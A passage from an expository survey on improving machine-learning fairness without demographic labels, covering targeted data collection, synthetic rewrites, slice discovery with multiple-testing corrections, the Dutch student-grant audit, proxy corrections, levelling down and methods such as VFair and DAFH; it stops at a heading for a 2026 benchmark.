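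The experiments simulated data collection by hiding labels in two existing datasets, one of census incomes and one of online comments. ISP started with a random sample and chose more examples over eight rounds until it had about half of the training data. In the census data, it collected 83.9% of the examples from the rare groups (women and non-white people with high incomes), compared with 79.1% for selection based on ordinary networks' uncertainty and 47.5% for random selection. The final model's worst-group accuracy was 75.3% with ISP and 65.8% with data chosen using ordinary networks.

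Better data don't explain all of that difference. A version of active learning based on JTT also collected 83.9% of the rare groups, but its final model reached only 69.5%. The final models also used reweighting, and ISP's used the gap *b* to decide which examples to weight up. Liu and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately, using the mean of overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy as the score:

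| Training examples | Census, no reweighting | Census, reweighted by gap | Comments, no reweighting | Comments, reweighted by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 69.2% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 77.6% |
| Chosen by ISP | 71.9% | 77.0% | 70.2% | 75.8% |

On the census data, choosing examples helped a little by itself and much more when combined with reweighting. On the comments, nearly all the improvement came from reweighting, and a reweighted random sample did slightly better than the reweighted examples ISP chose. The evidence for targeted collection therefore comes mostly from the census data.

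Collecting labels in practice would also be harder than revealing hidden ones. To label an applicant it is unsure about, a lender has to grant the loan and see whether the applicant repays.

### Generating examples for a found subset

When real examples are unavailable, a developer can generate artificial ones. *AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) does this for text. It represents each training text by an embedding and the model's predicted probabilities, links it to its 15 nearest neighbours, and uses densely linked communities as slices. A slice's *deficit* for a label is how far the label's frequency in the slice falls below its frequency in the whole training set. If 80% of all the lender's letters come from people who repaid, but only 25% of those in a district 7 slice do, the slice's deficit for "repaid" is 55 percentage points.

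The method then selects the hardest examples with the missing label and instructs a language model, Qwen3-32B, to rewrite them, changing the sentence structure and swapping names and places while keeping the text true to its label. A filter keeps at most two rewrites of each example, giving priority to those that differ in content from the original but receive a similar prediction from the current classifier. The cycle of training, slicing and rewriting runs for eight rounds. Neither training nor the choice of the final model uses group labels.

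On the worst group in each of five datasets, AIA² scored 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than the best competing method. Scores varied between runs by about as much (standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.9 points), so no single result is convincing, though AIA² led on all five datasets. With a different base network, AIA² tied for first on two of the three classification datasets and came behind JTT on the third.

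Replacing the rewrites with plain copies of the same examples lowered worst-group scores by 1.0 to 2.3 points on four datasets and raised them by 0.4 on the fifth, so the new wording seems to help a little. Replacing the slices with random subsets lowered scores by 0.9 to 2.7 points. The slices didn't have to match recorded groups to be useful. On one dataset of security documents, their agreement with the documents' sources was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, and the worst group still improved slightly.

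Rao and colleagues warn that generated texts may contain wrong labels, invented details and demographic bias, and that their filter can't remove all of these. Wrong labels are a particular risk because the method rewrites the hardest examples, which are the most likely to be mislabelled, as the Spotlight search of Amazon reviews showed. A faithful rewrite of a mislabelled review is also mislabelled. The filter does little to catch these errors because it compares the classifier's predictions for the rewrite and the original. If the classifier is wrong about the original, the filter selects for rewrites that the classifier gets wrong in the same way.

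A deficit may also reflect a real difference between groups. If people in district 7 really default more often, generating letters from imaginary residents who repaid will teach the classifier a repayment rate that is too high. The lender will have replaced one error with another, and some of the people it approves will take on debts they can't repay.

### When one repair harms another group

Repairing the training data for one subset changes the model for everyone. In simulations, *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the outcome is more common. The size and direction of the effect depend on the data. If too few of a group's cases are recorded, for example because doctors screen its members less often, reweighting may instead correct an error.

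The advice in that work is to check error rates group by group instead of relying on a parity score. Without group labels, the lender can do this only in part, by comparing error rates before and after the repair in every district, income band and subset it has found. The error rate for a small ethnic group spread across all of them could still rise without changing any of these figures much.

### How much of this work needs no group labels

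Most research on repairing data for fairness works with existing records. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviews 79 papers, of which 41 propose or study repairs and 38 are surveys. Of those 41 papers, 35 clean, reweight, remove or synthesise data, six deal with collecting more, and none do both. The most common repair, found in 23 papers, is to reduce the influence of harmful examples.

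New features, the remedy for noise, get almost no attention. The review lists only one paper that covers them, and that paper offers no practical strategy for collecting them. This is a slight undercount, because the review files Chen and colleagues' work only under new examples, although that work also discusses new features. Including it would bring the total to two, which is still very few.

The review doesn't sort the papers by whether they need group labels, so it doesn't show what share of them a lender without labels could use. Many of the repairs it describes need labels, such as sampling by protected category or rebalancing protected attributes. Slice Tuner, which divides a data-collection budget among slices of the data, might work with subsets discovered without group labels. AUTO-D3M, ISP and AIA² can repair a model without group labels, but in all three cases the researchers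 needed those labels to measure whether the model had improved on the worst group.

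## Whether a found subset is real and matches a protected group

A lender without group labels can't measure whether a repair helped group B. If it repairs the classifier for district 7 in the hope of helping B, it relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The classifier gives B worse results than it gives other people.
2. Membership of B leaves a trace in the recorded data.
3. The search finds that trace, and not a chance pattern or the trace of something else.
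4. Repairing the found subset improves results for B.

If each of the argument's four premises had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 41% chance of holding. In the loan example, the first three premises hold. The error rate is 40% in B and 5% in A, the district 7 rule selects 70 of B's 100 members, and 58% of the 120 people it selects are in B. But the lender sees only those 120 people, not which of them are in B.

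### Worse results, and a trace of the group

Whether a protected group gets worse results depends on the data and the measure. On the Adult income data, white men had the highest error rate. In the chest X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues, Black patients showed the largest disparity of any recorded group, but their results were better on one measure and worse on another. The model caught 60% of their true cases, compared with 47% for all patients, but it also raised false alarms on 11% of their healthy images, compared with 6% for all patients. A search for missed diagnoses would therefore rank Black patients as well served, while a search for false alarms would rank them as badly served.

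The trace has to be present in the members whom the model misjudges. In the loan example it is, because the slice contains 36 of B's 40 errors. A district could strongly indicate ethnicity and still be useless for this purpose if most of B's errors involved members who lived elsewhere.

### Why a search always turns up bad subsets

Suppose the classifier's true error rate were 8.5% for every kind of applicant, and a search tried 2,000 rules that each covered 50 people. The average rule would cover about four errors, but about 17 rules would cover ten or more by luck, giving an observed error rate of at least 20%. The search would report these rules because it reports the subsets with the highest error rates.

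Testing each of the 2,000 rules at the usual 5% level would still leave about 100 false alarms. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. This threshold is so strict that a rule covering 50 people needs at least 15 errors to pass. If the true error rate in that subset were 25%, almost three times the average, the test would miss it about three times out of four.

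*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues for a looser standard when an auditor only wants to flag groups for further inquiry, because a false flag does less harm than a false certificate of good performance. This standard limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

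p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k · α / m

and flags the first *k* groups. With 2,000 rules and α at 10%, a rule that is flagged alone needs a p-value below 0.005%, but if 100 rules qualify, the hundredth needs only 0.5%. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the same procedure to p-values that don't assume a particular distribution of errors. In simulations, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) found that a test of this kind detected more real violations than the standard t-test, especially in skewed data. Those simulations used groups that don't overlap, whereas the rules in a slice search overlap heavily.

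Both corrections require the number of tests in advance, which isn't known when a search stops once it has found enough slices. Slice Finder therefore uses *α-investing*, which starts with a budget for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery. Chung and colleagues risked the whole budget on every test because they assumed that the large slices tested first would include most of the real problems. In most of their experiments, though, they skipped significance testing and treated every slice as significant.

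### Search on one half, test on the other

A simpler protection is for the lender to search one half of its records and test only the resulting rules on the other half. If the search returns ten rules, the correction covers ten tests instead of 2,000. For "District 7 and repaid", the second half would contain about 60 members and 21 errors, compared with the five errors expected at an error rate of 8.5%. The chance of so many errors by luck is below one in ten million, so the rule would pass easily.

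In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 datasets in which bias was the same everywhere and ran a clustering algorithm on each. The clusters differed substantially in measured bias in the data used to form them. These differences vanished in fresh data, but testing five clusters there without a correction still produced far more false alarms than the intended 5%. The correction fixed this but made real differences harder to detect.

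Neither precaution shows that a subset is informative. The worst subgroup in the X-ray study had an accuracy of 61%, compared with 87% overall. But about 61% of its images showed an enlarged heart, compared with roughly 15% of all images, and the model is much less accurate on such images than on the rest. At its average accuracy for each of the two kinds of image, it would score about 65% on any set with that proportion of enlarged hearts. The subgroup also consists almost entirely of images that the model called positive, which is the only defining feature Bissoto and colleagues list for it. The model's overall rates imply that only about 58% of its positive calls are right. Collecting those calls would therefore give a set with similar accuracy, and that set would do just as badly in fresh data.

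*SubROC* (2025) guards against part of this problem by comparing each found subset with 1,000 random subsets of the held-out data that have the same size and mix of outcomes. This removes the effect of having many true cases, but not the effect of selecting by the model's predictions.

### The same records, two hidden groups

Suppose a subset passes every test. It may still have nothing to do with ethnicity. Here are two worlds in which the lender's records are identical, row by row:

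| The minority's 100 members | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| In the district 7 slice | 70 | 12 |
| Elsewhere | 30 | 88 |
| Errors among them | 40 | 8 or 9 |

The first world is the loan example. In the second, the minority is spread evenly and the classifier treats its members like everybody else. Since ethnicity isn't in the records, every search will return the same subset in both worlds. A repair would correct a serious disadvantage for the minority in the first world. In the second, it would help the residents of one district, who may well deserve it, but would help the minority no more than anyone else. The records show only that a hidden group of 100 has between 0 and 85 errors, and neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm would narrow that range.

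Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a related result about shortcuts. As in the coloured digits on which Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM, one feature agrees with the right answer 75% of the time and the other 85%, independently of each other. The data come in equal parts from two environments, such as two periods, but nobody recorded which example came from which. There are at least two ways in which such data could arise:

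- The 75% feature is a real cause with a constant link to the answer, and the other feature is a shortcut that agrees with the answer 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- The 85% feature is the real cause, and the other is a shortcut that agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

Both produce the same pooled table. Lin and colleagues prove that, for any such dataset, a different process with different stable features could have generated the same data.

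They also ran both cases with coloured digits. In the test data, the shortcut agreed with the answer only 10% of the time:

| Method | Accuracy when shape is the stable feature | Accuracy when colour is |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Training with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Every method without environment labels did well in at most one column. Only the last method, which received the environments, did well in both.

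### What extra information has to do

Full environment labels are more than a developer needs. Lin and colleagues show that some additional variable Z, such as the date or place of each record, is enough if it meets two conditions. Write H(Y | X) for the lowest log loss with which anyone can predict the answer Y from X, and ρ(Z) for a division of the data according to Z. The first condition is that for every such division,

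H(Y | stable features, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | stable features)

so that Z adds nothing to the prediction once the stable features are available. The second is that for each shortcut there is some division with

H(Y | shortcut) − H(Y | shortcut, ρ(Z)) ≥ C > 0

so that the shortcut's link to the answer visibly changes between the parts.

For the lender, Z could be the year of the loan. If living in district 7 predicted default only while the factory was closing, dividing the loans by year would expose the change, as the second condition requires. The first condition would fail if a recession made everybody default more often in some years and nothing else in the records reflected it. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for their method to work. The lender can't construct Z the way EIIL does, from the features and outcomes it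 already has, because an unrestricted division of that kind breaks the first condition.

In a test on CelebA, the task was to recognise smiles and the shortcut was the person's sex. With one additional annotation, such as whether the person looked young, the method's accuracy in the worst test setting was 47.6%, the same as with ordinary training. With seven annotations it rose to 67.3%. A method given the person's sex reached 75.0%.

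The lender could use the year of a loan to check whether the district is a shortcut, but not to find out who belongs to B. To determine which of the two worlds above is the real one, the lender needs information about ethnicity, such as census figures for each district.

### What the subsets in medical images have in common

Researchers who have demographic records can check the match directly. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* for chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, using a simplified version of Domino. They measured *purity*, the share of a subgroup's members who have its most common attribute, with a correction for small subgroups. Without that correction, the district 7 slice has a purity of 58% for ethnicity.

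The subgroups had low purity for sex, age and ethnicity in the X-rays, and low purity for sex in the skin images. The skin-image subgroups matched the colour and area of the lesions. One would expect this from a search that groups images by appearance, and it doesn't mean the search failed. When the researchers added artificial marks to X-rays and hid the record of one mark, the search found subgroups that revealed that mark's effect on accuracy.

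In the larger 2026 study, the fifteen subgroups differed most in how staff had taken the X-ray, for instance from the front or the side. Sex was mildly associated with five of them. Pacific Islander was the only ethnicity significantly associated with any subgroup, and only with one. Black patients had the largest disparity of any recorded group, but they were not significantly overrepresented or underrepresented in any of the fifteen. A hospital that used only the search would have missed this disparity, which a simple table by race revealed.

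### The Dutch student grant audit

The best evidence that found subsets can line up with a protected group comes from the Netherlands. Between 2012 and 2023, the government agency DUO used a simple rule to decide which students to investigate for wrongly claiming the grant for living away from their parents. The rule scored more than 350,000 students by type of education, age and distance from the parental home:

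risk score = education factor × (score for age and distance + adjustment)

The adjustment depended mainly on how long the student had lived away from home. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. Without the adjustment, an 18-year-old at the lowest vocational level who lived within a kilometre of home scored 1.2 × 100 = 120, while a 21-year-old at university who lived 30 kilometres away scored 0.8 × 20 = 16. The rule never used ethnicity, but in 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

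Holstege and colleagues tested whether an auditor without data on migration background could have noticed. They used records of the 248,649 students who received the grant in 2014, and left out 34,050 whose risk was "unknown", for example because DUO had no distance for them. That left 214,599. Their algorithm, *hierarchical bias-aware clustering*, works as follows:

1. Put all students in one cluster.
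2. Take the cluster in which the measure of bias, here whether the rule flagged a student as high risk, varies most.
3. Split it in two, assigning each student to the closer of two typical profiles.
4. Keep the split if both parts are large enough and at least one has a mean as high as the original cluster's.
5. Repeat with clusters not yet tried.

They formed the clusters using 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%. They then used national statistics for each combination of education, age and distance to estimate the share of students with a non-European background in each cluster.

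| Cluster | Students | Flagged as high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational education, closer to home | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University only, typically far from home | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

In the 2019 data, the algorithm found two clusters among 38,976 students. The cluster that the rule flagged more often also had a higher estimated share of students with a non-European background. The rule flagged 46% of that cluster and 17% of the other, and the estimated shares were 36% and 14%.

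The match is real but partial. By these figures, only about 35% of the students with a non-European background were in the most-flagged cluster, and 59% of the students in that cluster had a Dutch or other European background. If the rule flagged both backgrounds equally often within each cluster, it would have flagged about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others, a much smaller contrast than 50% against 3%.

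The audit was also an easy test for the search. The only features available for clustering were the rule's three main inputs, so groups that differed in those inputs were almost bound to differ in how often the rule flagged them. An auditor could have learned that the rule targets vocational students who live near their parents by reading it. The flags also had little influence on the clusters. The algorithm ran until it had tried every cluster, and its condition on the mean never blocks a split, because one part always has a mean at least as high as the whole. The flags could affect the clusters only through the choice of minimum size. The important discovery, that these students often had a non-European background, came from the national statistics.

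The audit measured how often students were flagged, not how often the rule was wrong. DUO knew the true outcome for only 3,179 students, whose cases its staff had reviewed by hand. Unequal flagging is relevant to indirect discrimination under European law, but it doesn't show whether the rule was wrong more often about one group than another. The audit is good evidence that a protected group can leave a strong trace in ordinary administrative data, but weak evidence that a search can pick out that trace among many others. It didn't test any repair.

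### Whether repairing a subset helps the group

Suppose the lender corrects six of the 42 errors in the district 7 slice, which lowers the slice's error rate from 35% to 30%. If all six were in A, B's error rate stays at 40%. If the six were chosen at random, about five would be in B, because B has 36 of the 42 errors.

Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, measured how much of such an improvement reaches the real group. They took a trained classifier and added a constant to the score of everyone in a proxy group, choosing the constants to meet a fairness goal for the proxy groups. On the Adult data, they used race as a proxy for sex and sex as a proxy for race. One goal was *accurate coverage*, meaning that the share of a group predicted to have a high income equals the share that really does. The other was equal opportunity. These are the average departures from each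 goal in the test data, in percentage points:

| Goal, and the groups measured | No correction | Correction by proxy group | Correction by true group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate coverage, sex | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Accurate coverage, race | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Equal opportunity, sex | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Equal opportunity, race | 8.7 | 8.5 | 4.7 |

The gains in coverage are surprising because race and sex are poor proxies for each other. Equal opportunity, which matters more to applicants who would repay, barely improved. It improved slightly more (to 5.4 for sex and 8.1 for race) when Gupta and colleagues chose the same constants to maximise accuracy instead, so the fairness goal does not explain the small gains.

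Corrections can also increase error. For a recommendation system used in 35 countries, correcting by language raised the average coverage error across countries from 21.9 to 23.9 points. Correcting by country raised it to 24.1, because many countries had too few examples for a reliable correction. Correcting only for the ten largest languages lowered the error to 20.8.

Even perfectly labelled groups can be the wrong ones to use when repairing a model. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) starts from a real case in which a chest X-ray model performed better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex did not help. The gap arose because men and women differed in how often they had chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as shortcuts. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the gap disappeared.

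Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets of images and text. In their X-ray version, the shortcut is a pacemaker. It agrees with the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other in the training data, and is uninformative in the test data. They then applied four methods of retraining with different ways of grouping the examples. Grouping by the attribute that showed the gap, such as sex, made overall performance worse than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments. The averages for two reweighting methods, measured across the groups with the visible gap, are:

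| Groups used in retraining | Accuracy in the worse-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (average-loss training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The groups with the visible gap | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Shortcut and right answer combined | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| The same, with half the group labels corrupted | 74.1% | 5.6 points |

The two sexes were already equal in number, so balancing them leaves the shortcut right for 87.5% of the training examples. Putting all the weight on one sex would lower that share to 80% at best. Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis lowers the share to 50%, which removes the shortcut.

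If the lender's classifier fails B because it uses district 7 as a shortcut, grouping the training data by district and outcome could help B more than grouping by ethnicity, and the found subset doesn't have to match B closely. But the experiments cover only gaps caused by a shortcut that the researchers planted. The researchers also recommend that developers keep measuring fairness on the groups they care about, which requires labels for those groups.

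### What a few group labels add

The lender can distinguish the two worlds with a small labelled sample. If it learned the ethnicity of 200 applicants chosen at random, about 20 would be in B. The estimate of B's error rate would be 40%, plus or minus 21 points, which is enough to show that B has a higher error rate than A but not how much higher. Asking only people in district 7 would be cheaper and would show whether the slice over-represents B. However, it would leave out the 30 members of B who are not in the slice.

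The people who answer may not be typical. Suppose that in B, 30% of the applicants whom the classifier classified correctly give their ethnicity, but only 5% of those it misclassified do so, perhaps because being turned down has made them distrust the lender. The sample then contains 18 correct decisions and 2 errors, and B's error rate appears to be 10%.

*Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where some groups are less willing to answer than others. Its model learns the probability that a member of each group withholds the label, and predicts the missing labels at the same time as the outcome. It keeps the predicted labels as probabilities, as LinkedIn's system does. It also prevents the fairness goal from influencing them, since the model could otherwise look fairer by reassigning people to different groups. In this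 model, the chance of an answer depends only on the group, so the method would not correct the example above, where that chance also depends on whether the classifier was wrong.

Another reason to collect some labels, according to Jiang and colleagues, is that clustering may recover the wrong trait. It might divide people by race when the developer is concerned about sex, and the developer could not detect the mistake from the clusters alone.

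### What an audit with incomplete data should report

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) simulated audits that recommend one of five training methods for models that make predictions from US census surveys. Hiding some or all of the labels for race and sex changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed it more often, in 53.8%. With no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, or 43.7% when switches between identical models are excluded.

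This doesn't show that labels are unnecessary, because Tomar hid them only from the training methods and always used the complete labels to measure the results, which the lender can't do. The rerun also drew different rows of data, so it overstates the effect of the random seed alone.

Tomar proposes that every such audit disclose nine things. Three describe the comparison: the methods considered, the rule for choosing between them, and which of them gave identical predictions. Three help readers judge how reliable the figures are: how much they change in a rerun, how many labels were available, and whether labels were missing more often for some groups. The remaining three cover differences between groups: gaps between groups defined by combinations such as race and sex, accuracy in the worst-served group, and which group that is. The last item needs care because rerunning an audit with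 complete labels often changed which group came out worst.

An audit that relies on found subsets should also state how many subsets the search examined, whether the reported error rates come from data the search didn't use, and what evidence, if any, links each subset to a protected group. Tomar notes that New York City already requires published audits of automated hiring tools to give the number of people whose demographic category is unknown.

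## What it costs in accuracy

Suppose a repair lowers the accuracy of the lender's classifier from 95% to 93% in A and raises it from 60% to 75% in B. The repaired classifier makes 18 more errors in A and 15 fewer in B, so average accuracy falls from 91.5% to 91.2%.

People who talk about the cost of fairness often mix up three different things. One is the fall in the average, here three more errors per thousand applicants. Another is harm to a group that was well served, here the 18 additional errors in A. The average hides most of that harm because the gains in B offset it. If B gains *b* points and A loses *a*, the average changes by

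0.1*b* − 0.9*a*

so it stays level when each point lost in A buys nine points in B. A repair that left A at 94% and B at 75% would raise the average to 92.1%, yet the classifier would still misjudge nine more people in A than before.

The remaining loss of accuracy comes from trying to correct errors that no model could avoid. Suppose ten members of B have identical records and eight of them repaid. The best prediction is that all ten will repay, which is wrong for two of them. A method that counts each misjudged person five times gives the two defaulters a combined weight of ten, against eight for the others. The classifier then predicts that all ten will default and makes eight errors instead of two.

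### Whether the average has to fall

If ordinary training finds the exact minimum, it picks the classifier in the set *H* with the lowest mean loss on the training data. Every other classifier in *H*, including any that helps the worst-off, then has a mean loss at least as high on that data. This does not prove that helping the worst-off must lower the lender's average accuracy, because the lender cares about errors on new applicants and can also change *H*.

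The trade-off occurs when groups follow conflicting patterns and the model is too simple to represent both. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, built an artificial example in which two hidden traits divide the population into four subgroups. In two subgroups, people with a positive label have higher values of both recorded features than people with a negative label, and in the other two this pattern is reversed. A linear classifier applies the same weights to everyone, so fitting one pattern better means fitting the other worse. Splitting the data by one trait doesn't help, because each half still contains both patterns.

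A more flexible model, such as the decision tree with a separate rule for district 7, can remove such a conflict. If the tree reached 95% in A and 75% in B, the average would rise to 93%. This would mean that A lost two points in the original repair because the model was too simple, not because helping B required it. When the problem is label noise, a more flexible model may only fit the wrong labels more closely.

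Average accuracy can also rise when the original model performed poorly on a subset it could have learned, as in the multiaccuracy experiment on the Adult data.

Whether average accuracy falls also depends on the mix of groups in the test data. With equal numbers from A and B, the same repair to the lender's classifier would raise average accuracy from 77.5% to 84%.

### Levelling down

The 60/60 classifier closes the gap by adding 315 errors in A without removing any in B. If equality is all that matters, making some people worse off and nobody better off counts as an improvement, which seems absurd. According to Temkin's *Egalitarianism Defended*, the philosopher Derek Parfit named this the *levelling-down objection* in a 1991 lecture.

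Training that penalises differences between groups can make a model less accurate for every group. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, trained models to recognise wavy hair in CelebA. With ordinary training, the share of people predicted to have wavy hair differed by about 33 percentage points between men and women. MCDP, a method that penalises such differences, reduced this gap to about 7 points, a large improvement in statistical parity. But accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.1% for the sex with lower accuracy and from 90.5% to 84.7% for the other.

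Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, notes that most egalitarians value the good being distributed as well as equality. They can reply that the 60/60 classifier is better in one respect, equality, but much worse overall. Gustafsson argues that the objection still has force against this view because, on one way of measuring inequality, it severely limits how much weight inequality can have.

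Another reply is that parity is a rule about how an institution may treat people, not a claim that equal outcomes are good in themselves. That explains why a gap can be wrong even if closing it benefits nobody, but it doesn't require the lender to close the gap by adding errors in A.

In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi give parity a narrower role. They start from an ideal distribution of benefits between individuals. Real systems always depart from this ideal, so an auditor should check how far they depart and whether the departures fall unfairly on some groups. If the lender's ideal is to lend to everyone who would repay and nobody else, the 60/60 classifier passes the check on groups but departs badly from the ideal, with 400 errors in 1,000 decisions.

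They also argue that the right aim depends on the context. In an example they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, ten people each need five units of food to survive, but there are only forty units. If each person got four units, everyone would die, while unequal shares could save eight people. Here it makes more sense to ask how many people have enough. A lender could likewise require at least 75% accuracy in every group. The 93/75 classifier meets that standard, but the original and the 60/60 classifier don't.

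The objection shows that parity should not be the only aim, but the gap is still worth measuring, because a 35-point difference in accuracy is a good reason to look for a cause.

### The no-harm condition

A developer can rule out levelling down by requiring that no group does worse than it would under ordinary training:

R_a(h) ≤ R_a(h_ordinary) for every group *a*

where R_a is the expected loss in group *a*. A classifier with 95% accuracy in A and 75% in B passes. The 60/60 classifier fails, and so does the 93/75 classifier that max-min fairness prefers. Tan and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both motivate the condition with medicine.

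The condition is harder to defend for loans. It would block a change that corrected 15 errors in B but added one in A. It also implies that A is entitled to its 95% accuracy, although some of that accuracy comes from A supplying nine-tenths of the training data.

A weak baseline makes the condition easier to meet. If the lender had tuned its ordinary classifier badly, reaching only 92% in A and 58% in B, the 93/75 classifier would pass. And without group labels, the lender can't check the condition for A and B. To avoid this problem, VFair applies "no harm" to the average over everyone, and the method of Cai and colleagues applies it to groups that the method learns from the data.

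### VFair: equal losses at the same average

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, start from the observation that if everybody had the same loss, every group would too, however anyone divided the population. VFair therefore minimises the spread of the losses while holding the mean near its best:

minimise σ subject to μ ≤ δ

Here μ is the mean loss, σ is the standard deviation of the loss, and δ is the lowest mean loss the model can reach. σ limits how far any group's mean loss can exceed μ. For a group with a share α of the population, the limit is σ · √((1 − α)/α), which is 3σ for a group that makes up one tenth of the population.

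In training, VFair gives each example the weight

wᵢ = λ + (ℓᵢ − μ)/σ

so examples with high losses count for more. It resets λ at each step to the larger of two numbers. One is just large enough that reducing the spread doesn't slow the reduction of the mean. The other, μ/σ, ensures that no example has a negative weight. Suppose the mean loss is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.4 and λ is 0.75. An applicant with a loss of 0.1 then has a weight of 0.25, and one with a loss of 1.5 has a weight of 3.75. Wang and colleagues say that a cap on these scores stops the model from focusing too much on outliers, but the clerk's mislabelled loans would still be among the examples with the largest weights. Training takes about twice as long as usual.

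VFair works best when the model predicts a number. The table shows mean squared errors, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. For LSAC and COMPAS, the researchers treated the yes-or-no outcome as a number, 1 or 0. In AgeDB, the task is to estimate a person's age from a photograph.

| Dataset | Training | Everyone | Worst-served group | Best-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAC | Average-loss | 12.88 | 19.75 | 12.42 |
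| LSAC | VFair | 12.95 | 19.08 | 12.45 |
| COMPAS | Average-loss | 23.08 | 24.49 | 21.99 |
| COMPAS | VFair | 23.15 | 23.83 | 22.90 |
| AgeDB | Average-loss | 4.25 | 4.32 | 4.17 |
| AgeDB | VFair | 3.57 | 3.63 | 3.51 |

On AgeDB both groups did better, so again there was no trade-off. On LSAC the worst-served group gained and the best-served group lost almost nothing. On COMPAS the gap narrowed by 1.57, but 0.91 of that was levelling down, since it came from a higher error in the best-served group. The average hardly moved, so the result still counts as "harmless" in the sense used for VFair.

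Worst-fraction training had much higher error, at 24.85 on LSAC and 24.97 on COMPAS. A model that predicts 0.5 for everybody has an error of exactly 25, so worst-fraction training barely improved on a constant guess, much like the coin-toss classifiers that Martinez and colleagues described.

Wang and colleagues concede that VFair usually brings little improvement in classification at the same accuracy. One reason is that a lower loss doesn't always change a decision. If the predicted probability of repayment rises from 0.2 to 0.45 for an applicant who would repay, the log loss falls by half, from 1.61 to 0.80, but the lender still rejects the applicant. If the loss only counts errors, its variance is *e*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the error rate, so it can't be reduced at the same accuracy. Every classifier with 85 errors in 1,000 has the same variance, whichever group the errors fall on.

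VFair did do better on one classification measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. On CelebA, VFair raised the worst group's F1 score from 70.2 to 75.7 and the overall score from 91.4 to 91.9. On Adult, it raised the worst group's score by only 0.6.

### A model for each learned group

Cai and colleagues divide the population and give each part its own model. In their method, *demographic-agnostic fairness without harm* (DAFH), a small neural network assigns each person to one of K parts from the recorded features, and each part *k* has its own simple classifier h_k. If h₀ is a single classifier trained on everybody, the aim is that for every part *k* and every other part *j*

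R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h₀) and R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h_j)

Each part should do at least as well with its own model as with the shared model or with another part's model. DAFH trains the division and the models together. For the lender, it might send residents of district 7 to one model and everybody else to another. The training objective penalizes uneven sizes because the network otherwise tends to put most people in one part.

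Accuracy on the Adult data was 83.4% with two parts, 81.3% with one shared model and 80.7% with separate models by race. On a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, it was 74.2% with two parts, 70.7% with one shared model and 65.9% with separate models by sex. Separate models by recorded trait thus did worse than one shared model, probably because each had less data to learn from.

But this comparison favours DAFH. The shared model is a single logistic regression, which is linear, while DAFH uses a neural network to choose between two logistic regressions. That extra flexibility alone might explain the higher accuracy. A single neural network would have been a fairer baseline, but the experiments don't include one.

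Cai and colleagues also report the share of people for whom the assigned model does no worse than any of the alternatives. Someone whom every model misjudges counts toward this share, so it can be high even when the models are poor. On Adult, the share rose from 90.7% with two parts to 94.0% with four, but overall accuracy fell to 81.0%, slightly below that of the shared model.

A bigger problem for the lender is that the guarantee covers the learned parts, not the protected groups. Suppose the model for district 7 corrects all six errors on the members of A who repaid there but makes three new errors on members of B. The district passes because it has three fewer errors overall, even though B is worse off. Cai and colleagues prove that DAFH can do at least as well as a division by the hidden trait, but only if the network can reproduce that trait from the features, which it can't do in the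 loan example.

On arrest records from COMPAS, one learned part had a larger share of non-white men under 45, and the other had a larger share of non-white women aged 25 to 45. The split was therefore somewhat related to race and sex, even though DAFH had no access to race. That could create a legal problem where the rules forbid using such traits in decisions.

### The 2026 benchmark

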